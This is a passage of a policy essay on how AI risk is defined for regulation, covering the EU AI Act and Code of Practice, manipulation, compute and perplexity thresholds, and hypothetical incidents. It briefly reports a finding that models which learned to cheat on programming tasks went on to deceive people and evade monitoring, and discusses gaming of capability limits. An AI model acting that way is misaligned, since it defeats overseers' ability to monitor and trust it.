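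Experts seem to want outsiders involved in these choices. In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society about thresholds for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below the thresholds. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. The researchers wrote the questions on the assumption that thresholds were worth having, so the survey gives little evidence about whether experts would prefer another approach. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits, since those limits determine how much danger the public has to accept.

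## The European Union's "systemic risk" and the case for a wider definition

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator wide powers over the developers of the most capable models. These developers must assess and reduce each *systemic risk* from their models and report each *serious incident*. Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in euros, and both cover kinds of harm that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

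### Two definitions without numbers

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
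- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and on to their customers.

The EU's definition covers a much wider range of harms than California's. For example, using a frontier model to swing a national election with invented scandals could count as a systemic risk because of the harm to society, even if nobody died and no property was damaged.

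The first condition is much narrower. If an employer screens job applicants with a small, cheap model that unfairly rejects women, this affects fundamental rights. But employers could have done the same with much older software, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

The dangers that meet that condition also change as the technology advances. If only the two best models can guide a novice through making a virus, the danger is specific to the frontier. If 50 models can do it three years later, a developer could argue that the danger no longer meets the definition, even though it has grown. Developers that measure uplift against a moving baseline have the same problem.

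The condition about the market looks odd beside a list of threats to health and safety, because a poisoning that killed 60 people in one town might barely affect European trade. The EU adopted the Act largely under its power to regulate the single market, which probably explains the wording. A court would be unlikely to exclude a mass poisoning because it had little effect on the market.

An incident or malfunction of an AI system is "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

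- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to meet the threshold, so nobody would have to decide, as they would in California, whether poisonings in ten towns were a "single incident". The entry on fundamental rights has no minimum, so, read literally, it covers a chatbot that unlawfully reveals one customer's home address.

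### How the Code of Practice turns the definition into duties

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to comply with the Act itself. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

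The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. The Code's suggested examples include discrimination, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and risks to animal welfare, but a signatory has to treat one of these as systemic only if it meets the Act's conditions.

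For each risk it identifies, the company describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The company then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally the measurable tiers that the Code requires, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests missed something. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold or recall the model.

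The Code therefore has a rule for stopping, but each company proposes the level of risk at which the rule applies. The company must justify that level to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

In unclear cases, signatories must interpret the Code in light of its objective, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer could still appeal to a rule's purpose to avoid a safeguard, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would have to explain how skipping the safeguard helped reduce risk.

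When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Outcome | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

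The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the countdown. Companies must report a cyberattack sooner than a death, which makes sense if officials need the fastest warning where they can still limit the damage.

Kaplan's complaint has some basis here, because a cybersecurity breach is not on the Act's list of serious incidents, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over any rival interpretation. A developer could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also led to one of the outcomes in the Act, such as serious harm to property. On that reading, the entry on breaches would only shorten a deadline. However, the instruction to interpret the Code by its purpose supports reporting a breach even without such an outcome, since stolen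 model weights are dangerous before anyone has used them.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Its AI Office instead held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

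According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

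As in California, the developer first decides whether a definition applies. But the Commission can overrule that decision without a court's approval, and a developer that disagrees must then go to court. A vague definition of "systemic risk" is therefore less convenient for developers than vague definitions in their own policies, which they interpret themselves.

### Harmful manipulation as a test case

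Harmful manipulation is the hardest of the four named risks to fit into a harm threshold, because a manipulated election might cause no deaths or property damage. The Code defines it as the risk of enabling someone to strategically distort people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations in which people do not notice the influence.

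The Code lets a signatory use other criteria when measurable tiers are unsuitable for a risk, except for the four named risks. Manipulation is one of the four, so a signatory must set measurable tiers for it, defined at least partly by what the model can do, and test the model against them before release.

In its public *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes three tiers for each of the other named risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI says it is in the "early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation, and that developers can often deal with it better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. This does not show that OpenAI has broken the Code, because the public document is a summary and the AI Office receives the full version. However, the full version is unlikely to contain well-tested tiers for a risk that OpenAI is still working out how to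 assess.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's preference. Suppose a short conversation with a model changes the votes of 2 people in 100. A campaign that reaches 500,000 voters wins over 10,000 of them, enough to overturn a majority of 8,000. If the developer notices the campaign and closes its accounts after 5,000 conversations, the campaign wins over only 100 voters. The model is equally persuasive in both cases, so a test of persuasiveness alone cannot predict the harm.

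But this is a reason to monitor the model as well as test it, and the Code already requires both. Monitoring helps little once anyone can download a model and run it privately. It may also miss a minister who asks a chatbot for advice every evening and gradually adopts its views, because that looks like ordinary use. OpenAI's description of the risk mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, but not high-stakes decision-makers. The campaigns are only examples, so the description doesn't necessarily exclude the minister, but staff who looked only for campaigns would miss this case.

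A developer could measure a model's persuasiveness before release by randomly assigning volunteers to discuss a policy with either the model or an experienced campaigner, then asking for their opinions again a month later. A tier might begin where the model changes more minds than the campaigner. The developer would still have to estimate how many people a hostile user could reach, but developers face similar uncertainty when they use trials with novices to assess biological weapons risk.

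The Act's two definitions also mean that a developer may have to prepare for manipulation before release without having to report it when it happens. A manipulated election is a serious incident only if it involves one of the listed outcomes, most plausibly a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. A campaign that selected its targets using illegally obtained data about their political opinions would probably qualify, but one that sent the same lies to everyone might not.

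### The argument against tying safety to catastrophe

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use conceptual engineering to argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. They oppose the way of thinking that would lead some people to exclude manipulation from a safety policy unless it could cause something much worse. They think many researchers would accept their definition if asked, but in practice treat the field as mainly about catastrophes from future systems, which makes work on bias, privacy and misinformation seem marginal.

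The argument is partly an ameliorative analysis, so it starts from the concept's purpose. The concept should explain why the standard topics of safety research belong to one field, and it should help people reduce harm from AI.

They argue that a definition based on catastrophe explains the field poorly, because much standard safety research has no special connection with catastrophe. Researchers can use the same methods to study why a model insults people and why it explains how to build a bomb. Both problems come from the text used to train the model, and a definition that assigns them to different fields hides their common origin.

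Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that such a definition also does worse at reducing harm. They compare two research communities. One judges each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, while the other considers only catastrophic harm from future systems and so automatically neglects some useful projects and some people who know how to reduce present harms. If two teams ran the same experiment, only the team that presented it as preparation for more powerful models would seem to be doing safety research. Companies could also talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

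A wider definition might take attention away from catastrophes, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on preventing them would lose only its automatic priority. They say people should still fund this work first if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect it doesn't, in which case giving it priority makes everyone less safe.

This reply is convincing if people can judge how much harm a project will prevent, which is much easier for some projects than for others. A funder can check whether a new method reduced bias in a hiring tool last year, but can only guess whether research on controlling future models will prevent a disaster that has never happened. If funders tend to choose what they can measure, reserving some money for preventing catastrophes could prevent more harm than judging every project separately.

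Their argument is also about which topics belong to a research field, and including a topic in a field does not require anyone to stop selling a product. The argument gives a developer good reasons to employ people who study many kinds of harm, but it does not show that all those harms should count towards a threshold for halting a release.

### When smaller harms add up

Kasirzadeh, who criticised deaths and financial losses as measures of catastrophe, gives even people who worry only about human survival a reason to care about smaller harms. She distinguishes *decisive* existential risk, where a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* risk, where many smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken a society's institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

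Imagine a country where people no longer trust the news because so much of it is fake, automated fraud has made banks reluctant to lend, and cyberattacks close a few hospitals every month. Then a serious epidemic begins. Many people ignore the health authorities, hospitals cannot cope, and the government falls. A regulator who checked each of the earlier problems against California's harm threshold would have found nothing to act on, because none came near it.

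If Kasirzadeh is right, a high harm threshold can miss the catastrophes it seems best suited to catch. The Code is better prepared for this kind of danger than California's law, because companies following it consider whether a risk could set off other risks and whether a model's *overall* systemic risk is acceptable. But each company assesses only its own models. If the fake news comes from one company's model and the cyberattacks from another's, neither company has to assess their combined risk.

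The claim that small harms could add up to a collapse is hard to test before the collapse happens, and almost any harm could contribute to one. A developer that had to prevent every possible contribution would not know where to stop. Accumulative risk is therefore a better reason for a government to track small harms across the whole industry than for one company to withhold one model.

### How the meaning of "safety" has grown

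*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how far the meaning of "safety" has already broadened. The term *concept creep* comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts. A concept can expand *vertically*, to cover milder cases, or *horizontally*, to cover new kinds of case. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The term later expanded vertically to include single or unintentional acts, and horizontally to include adults at work and messages online.

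Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering concept of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They find that AI safety has expanded vertically to include milder effects on people's emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to include existential risk and injustices such as algorithmic bias.

Existential risk is the surprising item on that list, because applying "safety" to human extinction and the loss of human autonomy stretches the word beyond its ordinary engineering meaning. People who want "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe sometimes say that including bias is a recent stretch of the word, but their own use stretches it too, so neither side can win the argument by claiming the original meaning.

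The same distinction applies to definitions of catastrophe. When California's legislators halved the number of victims required, they expanded the definition vertically. Europe's definition differs horizontally because it includes manipulation. Someone could support one kind of expansion and oppose the other, since lowering the number of deaths required would not extend a definition to elections.

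Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. They think it encourages developers to consider more ways a product could hurt people and to state which harms they claim to have dealt with. But it has caused conflict among researchers and could make "safety" too broad to be useful. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a declaration at the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US agency that protects workers from physical injury to also prevent discrimination and help people who have been laid off.

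Both sides worry about companies misusing the word "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow definition lets a company ignore present harms while sounding responsible. Fearnley and Habli report a concern that if the definition includes every desirable property, a company can present a model that is only more capable as a safer one.

### The developers' case for a short list

Tracking a risk properly takes a lot of work, which supports OpenAI's case for reserving its closest tracking for the worst risks. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of a systemic risk, with expert staff, plenty of computing power and usually outside evaluators. If a team of five spends 20 days on each risk, it needs 400 person-days to cover four risks and 1,400 to cover 14. A company that releases models every few months may respond to this workload by testing all 14 badly.

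The Code's drafters also wanted to limit its reach. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 companies. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. So although they put manipulation on the list, they did not want developers to treat every harm from AI as a systemic risk.

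A short list of risks can perpetuate itself. OpenAI closely tracks only risks it can measure, and a year after it dropped persuasion it was still working out how to assess manipulation. A company that only has to test for risks it can already measure has little reason to develop tests for the others, and the lack of tests then becomes a reason to keep leaving those risks out.

### Which purposes need a wide definition

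A wide definition with a low threshold works well for reporting incidents. Filing a report burdens a company far less than delaying a release, and officials may notice a pattern in small events that no single company can see. Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest here. The EU's version should be narrowed somewhat, because a law that treats one leaked address as a serious incident will produce reports that nobody reads. Regulators can correct that by publishing examples.

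A wide definition also suits the stage when a company is looking for new risks and choosing which experts to consult. Including a harm at that stage commits the company only to examining it, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for judging each harm on its merits applies fairly directly.

A rule for halting development or release needs a narrow definition. If hate speech could trigger it, a company would either never release a model or call a lot of hate speech acceptable. It might then also loosen its standard for acceptable help with a virus. The Code's rule applies to every systemic risk a company identifies, so companies have a reason to identify as few as possible beyond the four mandatory ones. The Commission could weaken that incentive by limiting the duty to stop to named risks, while still requiring companies to investigate and report the rest.

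Such a rule would be hard to apply to harmful manipulation, because nobody has yet connected a model's score on a persuasion test with an amount of harm closely enough to say when a company should withhold the model. Researchers need results from many models to make that connection, so there is a good case for requiring the tests now and deciding later whether a bad result should stop a release.

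## Computing power and prediction scores as thresholds

A developer can test a model's ability to persuade people or help with weapons only once the model exists, and the tests are slow and open to dispute. Lawmakers who want to settle in advance which companies must run these tests need something easier to measure. California, New York and the EU chose the amount of computing power used in training. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, based on how well a model predicts text.

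Drink-driving law works the same way. In Great Britain it is an offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood, however well the person is driving. It is a separate offence to drive while unfit because of alcohol, whatever the amount. The limit can therefore be exact without excusing unfit drivers who are under it.

### Counting operations

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). New York now uses the same figure. The EU presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

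A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold of 10^26, while using 17 trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^26. A project of this size is hard to hide. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 50,000 chips would take about 58 days to reach the threshold.

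*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this suited regulators. They could track chips and energy to find out who was building large models, and the resources that went into a model roughly predicted how capable it would be.

That link has since weakened. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts that developers made little further progress in scaling up *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They turned to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. California and the EU both count this later training towards the total. The preamble to the EU's act also counts the computing power used to generate synthetic data, which is text written by a model for use in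 training.

### Just under the line

A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under California's definition, however capable it is. A company cannot stay under the 10^26 threshold by moving work to a later stage of training, because the definition counts all stages together. For example, 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning total 1.1 × 10^26.

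Two companies might avoid California's rule by dividing a model's training between them. The state defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. If one company pretrains and publishes a model and another adds the reinforcement learning, the finished model can be over the threshold even though neither company has used enough computing power by itself. The legislature presumably wanted to exempt people like a student who briefly adapts a large public model, but the same wording seems to exempt both companies.

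*Distillation* leaves a wider gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model gains many of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the computing. If the larger model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 2 × 10^25, only the larger one is a frontier model under California's law. The rule on later training probably does not apply to the small one, because it is a new model rather than a modification of the larger one. Unlike California's law, New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million.

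Some of Anthropic's models may fall under California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. If McCandlish was leaving out reinforcement learning, the totals could be higher. If he was including it, some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" in California, and harm they caused could not result from a "catastrophic risk" as the main act defines it.

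The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whereas California's computing threshold is conclusive. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on test results, the number of business users and other evidence. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

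### A dangerous model and no sales

California reserves its heaviest duties for "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York adopted the same test. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that raised $2 billion and trained a model well above 10^26 operations but sold nothing would not count as large. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but California's framework requirement and fines would not apply to it. If its revenue then rose to $3 billion in 2027, it would become a large developer only in January 2028.

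New York's original act instead counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost almost $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that crossed the computing line would usually have crossed the spending line too, so the start-up would have counted as large. The start-up has $2 billion, so spending seems the better test of whether a company can afford safety staff.

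The usual argument for such cut-offs is that rules written for the largest companies would overburden smaller ones. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues on OpenAI's behalf that frontier rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. This reasoning does not fit this start-up, which has low sales but is not small in other respects.

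California's legislature knew about the gap. It said in its findings that more legislation might be needed once models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, became dangerous. It also told the state's Department of Technology, which recommends changes to these definitions each year, to prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training a model, and that outsiders can verify. Computing power meets all three criteria much better than a direct test of danger does. Waiting to regulate smaller companies is reasonable if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest companies' models, because lawmakers then get some warning before smaller companies catch up.

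### Should the numbers go up or down?

The department can recommend a new figure, but only the legislature can enact it. New York's new office can write rules to implement the act, but an agency normally cannot change a figure in a statute by rule. In the EU, the Commission can itself change the figure unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

Whether a computing-power threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The research group Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should therefore keep falling, while one meant to pick out the few most advanced models should rise as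 training runs grow.

The EU's definition of systemic risk concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the computing-power threshold. California's definition is a reason to lower it, because the harm required stays at 50 victims however good other models become. But a lower computing-power threshold would eventually cover hundreds of small developers, whom the threshold was partly meant to exempt.

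### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's proposal avoids part of this problem by measuring a result of training rather than the effort put into it. On 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its internal scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and suggested that developers agree on common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

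In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored a limit. The education writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

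*Perplexity* measures how surprised a model is by real text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the model's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

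OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. This is equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. No one could have told from those numbers beforehand that models would begin solving open problems at 2.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

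Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. AI passed people on this measure years ago, so perplexity can be used to rank models but not to measure how far a model exceeds people at other tasks.

Prediction loss has an advantage over a count of training operations because it falls when better software makes training more efficient, even if the number of operations stays the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A limit on operations could miss much of that change. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve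 comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". But Kaplan thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

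First, loss measures only pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

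A rule against a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had different scores (130, 133 and 140) despite nearly the same loss. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, so a loss limit could have allowed most of that period's progress.

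Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan further objects that a limit would make this worse, because companies would move their effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns the reward, including cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects Kaplan's warning with Anthropic's finding in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

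Kaplan has a stake in the question, since a limit would also apply to Anthropic. The loss figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI, but the capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index, so the first objection relies partly on Anthropic's own measurements. Pachocki's concession makes that objection easier to accept.

### How to look weaker than you are

The remaining drawback is that a company can alter its model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Since the limit would forbid a low loss, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is.

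*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a capable model can have a poor perplexity score. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that, but a milder version is harder to spot. If 1 token in 100 contains some rare symbol, and the model gives those tokens a probability of one in a million instead of one half, its loss rises by about 0.13. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score 0.89, which hides more than half of OpenAI's progress since GPT-3.5. Further training could later restore the model's ability to predict the symbol.

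Honest companies can also get different scores for the same ability. For example, two models might each have a total surprise of 120 on the same passage (the sum of −ln p over all its tokens). If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 150, the losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove that difference. But each company also tests on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. Larsen and colleagues expect a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

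Larsen and colleagues are more worried about the research companies do while waiting for the limit to rise. A company at the limit could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit rose. Someone could also steal the methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain time and companies could amend it as problems appeared. They would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

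That seems right for a temporary limit. An imperfect limit can still slow a company down, but Kaplan's figures show that it should not be the only limit. Kaplan would also measure overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, as Anthropic's trouble with its own research threshold showed.

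The same difficulty affects any stand-in for capability. Economists call it Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Computing power and loss tracked capability well while developers had no reason to improve capability independently of them. A legal threshold at 10^26 operations gives developers a reason to prefer distillation, and a loss limit would give them a reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

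### Deciding where to look

Neither number measures harm to victims or damage. Knowing that a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, or has a loss of 0.76, does not help an official decide whether ten poisonings were one incident or whether OpenAI should have reported the attack on Hugging Face. Strawson's complaint about changing the subject would be fair if a company offered either number as its answer to whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

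A proxy such as computing power works better for deciding which companies must examine their models, and when. Regulators can apply it before anyone knows a model's abilities, and a company cannot reinterpret it after seeing the test results, as it can with "meaningful" uplift. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer spends some weeks testing it. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, so the law needs another way to cover such models. California could let an official designate a smaller model when tests show dangerous abilities. Companies could then no longer be sure from a calculation alone whether the law covered them.

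Using a proxy to halt development is harder to justify because mistakes in either direction have much more serious consequences. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could at least continue once their monitoring was good enough, but perplexity cannot measure whether it is. Someone would have to decide which kinds of misconduct the monitoring must catch and how many failures are tolerable, which depends on how much harm a single failure could do.

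## The same incidents under different definitions

A government can use computing power and prediction loss to decide whose models to examine, but it needs a definition of harm to decide which outcomes to worry about. The easiest way to compare existing definitions is to apply them to the same events. The five events below are hypothetical. In each, the developer is a large company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice, its model exceeds every computing threshold, and all the laws apply, including New York's, which takes effect in January 2027.

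1. A man with no training in chemistry uses a model's help to make a toxic gas and releases it in a railway station. It kills 40 people and injures 5.
2. Hospitals in several countries use a model to check prescriptions. Its errors kill 300 patients over a year.
3. Trading agents that run on the same model all start selling at once. Shares lose $200 billion in value, and no physical property is damaged.
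4. Thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody is hurt.
5. A political group uses a model to run thousands of fake accounts, which change the result of a national election before anyone notices.

| Incident | California and New York | OpenAI, "severe harm" | Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | EU, "systemic risk" | EU, "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical release | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
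| Hospital errors | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Market crash | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stolen weights | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Changed election | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

A "yes" in the states' column would mean the developer has to report the event. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it would mean the outcome is as bad as the company's term requires. The EU has two columns because it uses one term for the dangers companies must prepare for and another for the events they must report.

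The noes for California and New York partly reflect the choice of incidents, each of which is near the edge of some definition. The definitions agree about extreme cases. All of them would cover a case where a model gave a novice expert-level help with a virus that killed a million people.

### The chemical release

The gas killed or injured 45 people. California and New York set their thresholds at more than 50, so the incident would have met them with six more victims. OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" would require about 2,000 victims.

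Developers must report harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk. The definition refers to a risk of *more than 50* victims, so the natural reading is that the risk has not materialised until there are that many. A lawyer for the state could still argue that the risk did materialise and that the death toll was low only by luck, since the same gas could easily have killed 200 people in a busier station.

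The answer also affects whether the developer must warn anyone of further danger. SB 53 requires a developer to warn the police or another authority within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life, but only for critical safety incidents. Suppose the poisoner is still free with enough gas for a second attack, and the developer finds his conversations with its model. SB 53 does not clearly require the developer to tell anyone, although most companies would call the police anyway and other laws might require it.

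Although the answer for California is "no", its term describes a risk, and a model that helped kill 40 people could presumably help kill 60. A large developer therefore has to deal with such attacks in its framework, even though it does not have to report this one.

In the EU, one death is enough to require a report, and the developer must send the first one within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. Chemical attacks are also one of the Code's four named risks, so the developer must have assessed this danger before release, and it may keep offering the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a serious incident as an example of an event that could undermine the company's earlier judgement that a risk was acceptable, in which case OpenAI would repeat the assessment and update its report on the model.

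OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar provision that does not depend on the death toll. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will review whether they are sufficient. A poisoner who got past the safeguards would be good evidence.

### The hospital errors

The answer under California's definition is "no" because it also requires the model to help with a weapon, commit an attack or one of the listed crimes without oversight, or evade control, and giving the wrong dose is none of these. The deaths may not count as a "single incident" either, since they happened in many places over a year, but the answer would be the same if a faulty update had killed all 300 patients in one night.

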